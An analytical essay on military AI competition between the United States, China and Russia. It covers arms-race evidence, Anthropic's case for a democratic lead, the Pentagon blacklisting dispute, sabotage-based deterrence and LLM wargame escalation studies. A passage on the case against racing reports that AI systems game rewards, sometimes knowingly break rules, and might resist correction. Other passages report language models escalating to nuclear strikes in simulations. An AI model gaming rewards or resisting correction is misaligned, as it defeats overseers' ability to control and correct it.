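In an arms race, both sides grow their forces quickly and each responds to the other. The clearest public example of such a response began at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, where Xi Jinping showed Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un several drones designed to fly into battle beside fighter jets. Three US officials told The New York Times that Pentagon officials concluded the American programme was behind and pressed companies to speed up. In March 2026 the defence company Anduril began making a similar aircraft, the Fury, at a factory in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official described this as part of an effort to close the gap with China.

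The US Air Force chose Anduril to develop the aircraft in April 2024, and the company announced the factory in January 2025, so the parade cannot explain the programme itself. At most, the Chinese drones sped up production by three months. The officials also drew their conclusions from a parade, where a country can easily exaggerate its strength. According to a well-known account, Soviet bombers flew past foreign observers in Moscow in 1955, then circled round and passed again to make the fleet look larger.

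China also reacts to American programmes. Emelia Probasco of CSET, who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, found an attempt to replicate the Joint Fires Network, an American system that lets a sensor in one part of the world direct a strike from another. Copying a useful system is a fairly ordinary reaction, though, and European armies have adopted American methods for decades without racing the United States.

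The American drone effort as a whole may be the best evidence of an arms race. The Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones, in 2023 to counter China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. Replicator was intended particularly for the Pacific and is now part of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

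Officials, however, justified the much larger 2027 request mainly by pointing to other wars. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped to present the budget, told DefenseScoop that the United States needed to learn from the cheap drone-on-drone fighting in Ukraine to protect its own forces. The Department of War likewise cites "lessons learned from recent conflicts" as a reason to buy small attack drones. The Senate committee cites both the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and the slow use of lessons from modern battlefields.

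This kind of growth does not fit obviously into Wallace's definition, because it is neither domestic in origin nor a response to Chinese weapons. If the war in Ukraine had shown that drones were useless, the Pentagon would probably be asking for much less money, whatever weapons China had paraded. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think that smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI because they test new weapons and spread knowledge of them. Whether this makes a great-power war more likely depends partly, they think, on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

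Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, told The New York Times that Russia, China and the United States were all building AI weapons as a deterrent and for "mutually assured destruction". He sells such weapons and benefits if governments see the competition this way.

On present evidence, the three-way competition does not meet Wallace's definition. American military spending is growing abnormally fast, but Chinese spending is growing steadily, and Russia's increase is mainly a response to Ukraine. American and Chinese programmes for drones that accompany fighters come closer to meeting it, because each government watches the other's aircraft and at least one has sped up its work as a result. Russian and Ukrainian forces react to each other most clearly, but most scholars keep the term "arms race" for rivals who are not yet at war. "Security dilemma" better describes the relationship between Washington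 and Beijing, which could become an arms race if Congress funded most of the 2027 request and China responded.

### Whether arms races cause wars

Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965 and found that those preceded by an arms race nearly always ended in war. In 1983 Paul Diehl reworked the analysis and found a much weaker connection.

| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
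|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Wallace and Diehl reached different results mainly because they counted differently. Wallace treated each pair of countries in a world war as a separate case, so the two world wars accounted for many of his 26 wars. Under his measure, a rapid buildup by only one country could also count as an arms race, whereas Diehl required both countries to build up rapidly. Diehl found that most wars began without an arms race and that most arms races did not lead to war.

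Both studies looked only at states already in a serious dispute. If a build-up deters a rival from starting a dispute, that success is missing from the data, and arms races look more dangerous than they are. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem by comparing rival states that were in arms races to rival states that were not. The racing rivals were more likely to get into disputes and to go to war.

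A war that follows an arms buildup doesn't prove that the buildup caused it, because governments that expect to fight buy weapons. Germany rearmed in the 1930s for a war that Hitler already intended. Arming may also be the right response to such a government, and Glaser argues that a state can be better off competing even when it knows its rival will respond.

Susan Sample found in the late 1990s that arms build-ups by both sides made a dispute more likely to end in war, but that the connection disappeared after 1945. Nuclear weapons are the most likely explanation, since leaders who might lose whole cities have more reason to settle a dispute. The United States, China and Russia all have nuclear weapons, so the period after 1945 is the better comparison for military AI. But that period is short and had very few wars between major powers, and its build-ups took place when people made the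 decisions to fire.

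## The argument that democracies must keep a lead, and the danger that a lead invites attack

A government can accept that an arms race is dangerous and still believe that losing one would be worse. Dario Amodei applies this reasoning to AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that democracies must reach the most powerful systems before authoritarian states do. In May, Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, gave a figure in its paper *2028* for the lead it wanted.

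Both texts therefore express the view of one company, which has a stake in it. Anthropic sells AI to governments. Its 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, but by May 2026 its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress. Limits on its Chinese competitors are probably worth more to Anthropic than any military contract. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses the company of exaggerating dangers to win rules that would mainly burden open models, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, has made a similar charge, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

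### The case for a lead

The argument concerns what Amodei calls "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It would run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January he thought it could be only one or two years away, but could also be considerably further off.

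A government with such a system could design better drones and build them faster. It could probably break into almost any computer, make sense of the messages it found, and get advice on diplomacy and war from what Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck".

Amodei isn't sure that the threat of nuclear retaliation would still deter a country with powerful AI. Such AI might make it possible to detect and destroy missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear forces, or attack the satellites used to spot launches. A government might also use surveillance and propaganda to take control of another country so gradually that a nuclear response never made sense. Amodei concedes that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume so.

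He also doubts that a country with weaker AI could defend itself by other means, since it would need comparable AI to build equally good drones or repair its software as quickly. The leader's gains might also compound, because each generation of AI helps build the next. He therefore wants to prevent any authoritarian state from reaching this self-improving stage first.

Amodei's most important recommendation is to stop selling China advanced chips, the machines that make them, and data centres. He compares such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He thinks China is several years behind in mass-producing the best chips, and that powerful AI will probably arrive before it catches up. He also wants democracies to equip their armed forces and intelligence services with AI, and gives priority to Ukraine and Taiwan.

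Anthropic thinks that if Washington closes the gaps in its controls now, democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. China would then not match a major American model released that year until 2029 or 2030. The company expects an overwhelming lead to deter aggression. It also expects a wide lead to be safer than a narrow one, because laboratories in close competition feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. As evidence that Chinese laboratories would not be cautious on their own, it cites a 2025 count in which only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety results.

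### How large the lead is

In May Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. Seven months later the lead looked no larger. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest downloadable model, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI estimated in October that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The lead Anthropic hopes for is therefore four to eight times the general lead and roughly two to four times the lead in cybersecurity.

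Both figures could be misleading. Anthropic notes that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves, so a comparison based on downloadable models may overstate the American lead. But American companies also hold models back. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners in April, and a comparison of publicly sold models leaves out such systems.

The gap in compute is much larger. An analysis that Anthropic cites found that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

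China is short of chips but only months behind, which Anthropic attributes to Chinese laboratories getting round American controls. Some chips are smuggled in, and federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Laboratories also use chips abroad. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Chinese laboratories also use distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one, and Anthropic says they open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers.

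Another explanation is that following takes less work than leading, because a laboratory that knows a method works can skip the failed experiments that led to it. If this is most of the explanation, tighter controls would lengthen the lead by less than Anthropic expects.

When Anthropic published *2028*, American law restricted the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost remote access to advanced chips entirely. It will take months to see whether the rule has that effect. American policy has also been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues point out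 that the government had earlier let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

### Whether a better model makes a stronger military

A model has no military use until soldiers, analysts or hackers can work with it. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, stressed how slowly armed forces absorb technology. Speaking to Pruet and colleagues, he compared the problem to a feast in front of someone whose "jaw is wired shut". Anthropic, by contrast, expects a government that controls a model with a new military ability to field it in "weeks, not years".

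The disagreement matters because slow adoption can cancel a lead. If the American lead in models is *L* months, and American and Chinese forces take *A* and *B* months to put a new model to use, American forces get the ability first by *L* + *B* − *A* months. These figures are only illustrative:

| Lead in models | American adoption | Chinese adoption | Who fields the ability first |
|---|---|---|---|
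| 3 months | 12 months | 6 months | China, by 3 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 6 months | United States, by 3 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 6 months | United States, by 8 months |
| 18 months | 12 months | 6 months | United States, by 12 months |

The third row assumes that Hegseth's 30-day target is met in practice. Nobody outside China knows what belongs in the Chinese column. Anthropic itself accepts that China could make up for having weaker models by adopting AI faster.

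In 2026 the American government was slow to adopt models in which the United States held a lead. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in early June, agencies that wanted Mythos were still waiting for the White House to explain how they could use it. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic then switched both models off for every customer until the department lifted the order on 30 June, as Harris and Cho recount. That month parts of the NSA, one of the agencies best able to use such a model, lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

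A lead in AI models should turn into a military lead fastest in cyber operations, because the product is software and the attacker needs no factory. This takes longer with drones, because better guidance software has to fit the onboard computer, and someone has to build the drones and train their crews. Pruet and colleagues compare AI today with the first electric factories, whose owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and gained little until they redesigned the work.

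### Whether a lead would grow

Amodei's fear of a runaway leader depends on how self-improvement works. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research once it reaches a certain level, and one country reaches this level three months before its rival. During those three months the leader makes six months' progress at the old pace. The rival then reaches the same level, its research also doubles in pace, and it makes the same progress in three months. It is still three months behind, although the difference between the two countries' best models has doubled.

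If the pace rose tenfold instead, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Self-improvement makes a short lead more valuable without lengthening it. The lead grows only if the leader also has something its rival lacks, such as more chips for experiments, and it shrinks if the rival can copy its work. This is why Anthropic's proposals focus on chips and distillation.

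Stealing a model could end the lead much faster than distilling one. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people.) A country that stole a finished model would still need chips to run millions of copies, so export controls would limit what it gained. But Rendall and colleagues, who include Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, expect improved methods eventually to let people build very dangerous AI on ordinary hardware. Export controls would then delay rivals but not stop them.

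Even a large lead need not give a country a decisive advantage, meaning one so great that its rivals could no longer resist it. In Ukraine, falling several months behind in drone technology has led to the loss of lives and territory but has not settled the war. Pruet and colleagues describe one way a larger jump in advantage might happen. A military plan can contain a trap that only someone who thinks far enough ahead can see. If seeing it takes eight moves, a planner who looks seven ahead will walk into it, while an opponent who looks nine ahead can set it on purpose. Extra computing power then brings little benefit until it lets a planner see the trap, and then it brings a great deal. It is unclear how many real campaigns work like this, since weather, broken lorries and frightened soldiers spoil most long plans.

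### Who would restrain the leader

A lead for democracies is safe only if their governments use it well. Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second on his list of actors to worry about, after the Chinese Communist Party. Repression has always needed many people willing to carry it out, and AI could replace most of them. Amodei would therefore let democracies use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

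Amodei rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and doubts that existing law is enough to prevent them. The US government could probably record every conversation on public streets without violating the constitution. Until now nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe the recordings and work out the loyalties of most citizens. Autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy have legitimate uses, so he asks for caution instead of a ban. His main fear is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", and a handful of people could run an army of drones that never refuses an order. He also names AI companies as a danger, which he calls awkward to say as the head of one.

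A month after the essay, a version of these limits led to Anthropic's break with the Pentagon over "any lawful use". The company thought that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans violated their rights. Trump and Hegseth announced the company's blacklisting on 27 February 2026.

The Pentagon argues that a military cannot depend on software whose supplier might decide, in the middle of a war, that an operation breaks its rules. Officials feared that people would die if Anthropic's model refused to cooperate. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that they pointed to an agency where the model had refused to answer researchers' questions, and to a possible operation that Anthropic had called a breach of its terms. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general,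 wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

This is a serious argument and partly a democratic one, since American voters elected the president and not Amodei. Its weakness is its reliance on the word "lawful", because a promise to obey the law gives citizens little protection if the law has not caught up with what AI can do, as in the example of the street recordings.

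The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to win two cases. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation, along with Hegseth's order that other military contractors stop doing business with the company. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin called the government's record "slim". She concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them, and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its model.

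The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one, on 25 September. The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The judges disagreed mainly about whether this second law requires a supplier to have hostile intent.

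Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary, criticizes the ruling. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, but the majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The firm points out that the same reasoning might apply to a cloud provider that threatened to cut off a government department over unpaid bills. When the same court refused to suspend the ban in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

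On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

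Anthropic's refusal did little to restrain the Pentagon, which by 1 May had agreements with eight other technology companies for its classified systems. The dispute did not end Anthropic's business with the state either. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that on 27 October the company agreed to sell Claude to federal, state and local bodies at a 40 per cent discount, and that by the company's count about 500 of them already use it. If a company's contract terms cannot bind the leading democracy, the limits Amodei wants would have to come from Congress or the courts, and Congress has not yet enacted them.

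### Why a rival might strike first

An American lead large enough to reassure Washington could frighten Beijing. States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes started preventive wars, and Rendall and colleagues ask whether AI could provoke another. Chinese leaders who expected their country to stay permanently behind would put a lower value on not attacking (*S* in the earlier formula).

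Chinese speakers have objected fairly strongly to American dominance. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, the Centre for China and Globalisation, told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He suggested that China's control of rare earths could limit Washington's ability to turn AI into weapons, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao does not speak for the government, whose language is milder. In 2023 Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative opposed technological monopolies and "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. None of these statements threatens force, and China is much more likely to withhold minerals than to bomb data centres.

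#### Submarines as the example

A rival might fear advances in submarine detection, for example. A country whose enemy destroyed all its missiles on land could still retaliate from submarines, provided the enemy couldn't find them. Three NATO members and Russia treat this ability to retaliate as a central part of their nuclear deterrence. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster, so that scientists make a century's progress in the next ten years. Detection science would then be about 50 years beyond the level that planners expected at the end of the life of the US Columbia-class submarines, and the last of the 12 planned submarines would not yet have made its first deployment.

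Submarines can be detected magnetically because their metal hulls slightly distort the magnetic field around them. Superconducting sensors can pick up extremely small distortions, but they only work at very low temperatures, which makes them awkward to use at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough by February 2026. AI can also help separate a submarine's signal from background noise and combine readings from different kinds of sensor.

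Finding submarines would be hard even with much better sensors. At a distance, the distortion weakens with the cube of the range, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive detects a submarine only ten times as far away. If today's sensor works at 1 kilometre and the improved one at 10, each improved sensor would cover about 314 square kilometres, and it would take roughly 32,000 of them to cover a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres all at once. Fewer sensors could sweep the area by moving, but a submarine could slip through between passes. A country would therefore need a large drone fleet as well as the scientific discovery that made the better sensors possible.

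An attacker would also need to find nearly every submarine at about the same time. If ten were at sea and the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each, its chance of sinking all ten would be about 35 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each, at least one would survive about a tenth of the time, and one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. This supports James Fearon's doubts that AI could make submarines easy to find.

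Fear of detection could still do harm. Rendall and colleagues note that governments worried about a first strike might be quick to act in a crisis, even if their worries were unjustified. A government whose submarines might become detectable also has reason to interfere with a rival's research early, while the submarines are still safe. But much of that research could take place inside a data centre, where the government may not be able to see it. It would have to decide whether to attack the data centre based on what the computers might be working on.

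#### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), suggest that this fear could keep the peace. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. If one country tried to gain dominance by building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Governments would expect this response, so none would try.

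Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt's company makes the Hornet drones that Ukraine uses, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplied data services to the Pentagon. Yet they expect rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance before it succeeds, which is awkward for advocates of a commanding American lead.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as nuclear threats do. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a data centre training a model for chemistry looks much like one training a model for war. Governments might therefore act too late or attack a harmless project. Sabotage may also fail because a developer can keep copies of its work and start again elsewhere. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, has proposed changes he thinks the plan needs before it could deter anyone.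 Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025).

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They also think that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to attack over it. The risk would rise if it became clear that one side's AI was rapidly improving itself. Washington risked nuclear war in 1962 over missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it thought that waiting meant permanent defeat.

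A calculation shows why covert sabotage is much more likely than bombing. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the leader gained a decisive advantage. Let *d* be the chance that the leader's project would produce one, *q* the chance that an attack would stop the project, and *C* what the rival would lose by attacking, including through retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if 100 × *d* × *q* is greater than *C*.

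| Form of attack | Chance of stopping the project (*q*) | Cost (*C*) | Worthwhile if *d* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret cyberattack | 30% | 5 | 17% |
| Missile strike, limited retaliation | 60% | 40 | 67% |
| Missile strike, nuclear retaliation | 60% | 500 | never |

The numbers are invented, but the ordering is plausible. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. It delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it, and Iran did not go to war over it. A government that thought a rival's AI posed only a moderate danger might try something similar. The victim might treat it as a serious attack, particularly if it also shut down a city's electricity.

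Taiwan complicates the calculation because its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Export controls could add to this risk because China has less to lose by invading if it already cannot buy Taiwan's best chips. A war that stopped production would then hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones. But Chinese industry also depends on Taiwan for many ordinary chips that the controls do not cover.

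### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is not in any country's own interest. They think a race would raise the risk of nuclear war and leave too little time for safety research, and that the winner might not be able to dominate the losers. They would prefer that governments cooperate, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence.

In October 2026, they and Rendall described three ways a race could go wrong. The United States could lose it, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the winning AI. Developers train AI systems by rewarding results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward, in some cases by knowingly breaking rules. A far more capable system might resist attempts to correct it. Amodei rejects the claim that a loss of control is inevitable, but calls it a real risk with "a measurable probability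 of happening".

The two sides differ over what a lead would do to that risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend some of that time making sure its systems were under control, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Anthropic similarly predicts that a close race would discourage companies and governments from taking precautions.

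Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and would then accept American terms. It also assumes Washington would care enough about safety to give up part of its lead. An American monopoly might also help a would-be dictator at home, which is the danger Amodei's limits address.

They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy and control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that American actors have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a secret programme would leave few public signs. Anthropic points out that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, but this spending does not show that its leaders are pursuing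 superintelligence, because a country may want chips for phones, factories and ordinary weapons.

If China is not racing, an American campaign for a 24-month lead could persuade it to start. If China is already racing, an American slowdown would give up part of a lead that appears to be only a few months. Export controls slow China without requiring the United States to build anything faster, so a government could combine them with more careful development at home. Chinese leaders may still see them, however, as an attempt to keep their country permanently behind.

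No government has had a two-year lead, so neither side can yet show how one would behave with it. The present American government has a short lead, and the signs so far favour the critics. It says that it wants "global AI dominance", and in a January memo Hegseth told the Pentagon to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Anthropic could answer that a narrow lead causes such haste.

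## How speed and error could turn competition into war

A preventive attack is a deliberate choice, but haste and machine error can also cause a war that no government wants. Rivals could deploy AI that fails because they did not test it properly, people could believe false output, or machines could leave people too little time to think.

### Cutting corners to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams that skimp on safety to be the first to build powerful AI. The model was not meant to describe armies.

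Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values winning with a working AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

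In an example with two teams, *µ* and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both take every precaution, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning with an AI that works. If one cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60 per cent, and its chance of winning with an AI that works rises to about 54 per cent. The other team has the same reason to cut. Each keeps cutting in response to the other until both reach 0.5, where the reliability lost in a further cut would outweigh the speed gained. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team's chance of winning with an AI that works has fallen from 50 to 25 per cent.

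With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
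| Capability matters twice as much (*µ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams | 67% | 75% | 75% |

Surprisingly, disaster is more likely in this model when teams know more about each other. When every team's capability is public and *e* is 1, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a lead of 0.1 means a safety level of 0.1. In Richardson's equations, ignorance increased the danger, because governments that could not see a rival's arms overestimated them and armed faster. Ignorance is safer in this model only because each team expects its rival to be average, so defence planners who assume the worst would lose that benefit.

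Rivals can undercut each other on weapons testing too, because testing takes time and an army that skips it can field a system sooner. Hegseth openly accepted this tradeoff in the January memo.

Other parts of the model don't fit weapons. In the model, the first powerful AI ends the race, whereas an army that fields a drone early gains a few months and can withdraw the drone if it fails. The model's disaster also hurts everyone equally, but an unreliable weapon usually hurts its owner first. If a failure harmed only the side that fielded the weapon and let its rival win, two teams with the same numbers as before would each choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of failure would fall from 50 to 25 per cent. Russia seems to have shown this kind of caution when it temporarily removed machine vision from the Lancet after early problems.

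Armies learn quickly about faults that appear every day, but much more slowly about faults that harm other people or appear only in a confrontation with a nuclear power. They can find out whether a drone can follow a lorry by flying it thousands of times. A program that interprets Chinese naval movements, however, may seem to work well for years because nothing tests it until there is a crisis.

### The Chinese ship

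In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. CNN first reported this on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

The case started with information from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepted signals and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

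According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the military already had aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board the ship when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. It is also not publicly known what prompted the late second look, or whether Beijing knew what was about to happen.

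One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and China might only have protested. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none, and Beijing was furious but did not fight. However, that inspection followed weeks of negotiation, and armed Americans boarding a ship without warning during a regional war would have been more dangerous.

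The *Yinhe* incident also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 2026 the report's format may have mattered as much as the error, because AI made a chatbot's guess look like a standard intelligence report, and people who receive such reports tend to assume that somebody has checked them.

AI can also produce more reports than reviewers can check carefully. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 reports a month, 10 of them false, and two reviewers each catch 80 per cent of the false ones. On average, 0.4 false reports a month get through. If AI triples the number of reports and the hurried reviewers each catch only half of the false ones, 7.5 get through, almost 19 times as many. These figures are invented, and better software could reduce the share of false reports. But intelligence experts told CNN that parts of the American government use different tools and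 safety standards, and have no common way to verify the results.

### Less time to check

Officials caught the mistake partly because ships are slow, which gave them time to check. Suppose each minute of checking has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a false report. Two minutes of checking would expose it 19 per cent of the time, ten minutes 65 per cent and half an hour 96 per cent.

AI can reduce the time commanders have to check a warning or a target. Software like Maven shortens the time between finding a target and striking it, so an attack may be ready before anyone has begun to doubt the data. If a rival can use similar software to find and hit a missile launcher within minutes, a commander who waits for confirmation may lose the launcher. Each side then has a reason to hand more of the decision to machines, which gives the other side even less time.

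Autonomous weapons could leave commanders no time to intervene. If two groups of armed drone boats meet in the Taiwan Strait and each has orders to return fire, a single malfunction could start an exchange that ends before either headquarters has heard about it. Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. Nobody has the authority to halt both navies in the way a stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone.

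### Language models as leaders in a crisis

Researchers have tried to find out what AI would do if people had too little time to make decisions themselves. In nearly all these experiments, a language model plays a national leader or adviser in an invented crisis, and the researchers record its choices.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for later studies. In each simulation, eight copies of one language model each ran an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and another model summarised the results. All five models tested escalated to some degree, often without warning. The countries tended to arm against each other, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons.

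Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that users can easily control this escalation. They repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering its temperature, which sets how random its answers are, cut the average escalation score by up to 48 per cent. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature.

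The results come from one model and one scenario, and some escalation continued even with the better prompt. The experiment also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims. If fewer than 50 extra words can make a model much calmer, a few others could probably make it more aggressive. Much therefore depends on who writes the instructions, and in a crisis that person may be frightened or under orders to win.

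#### Comparisons with people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares language models with 214 national security experts, who played a wargame in 48 teams. In the scenario, a crowd of Chinese militia boats confronts an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The teams recommend rules for using a new AI weapon. After it misfires and kills some of the militia, they advise the president on what to do next.

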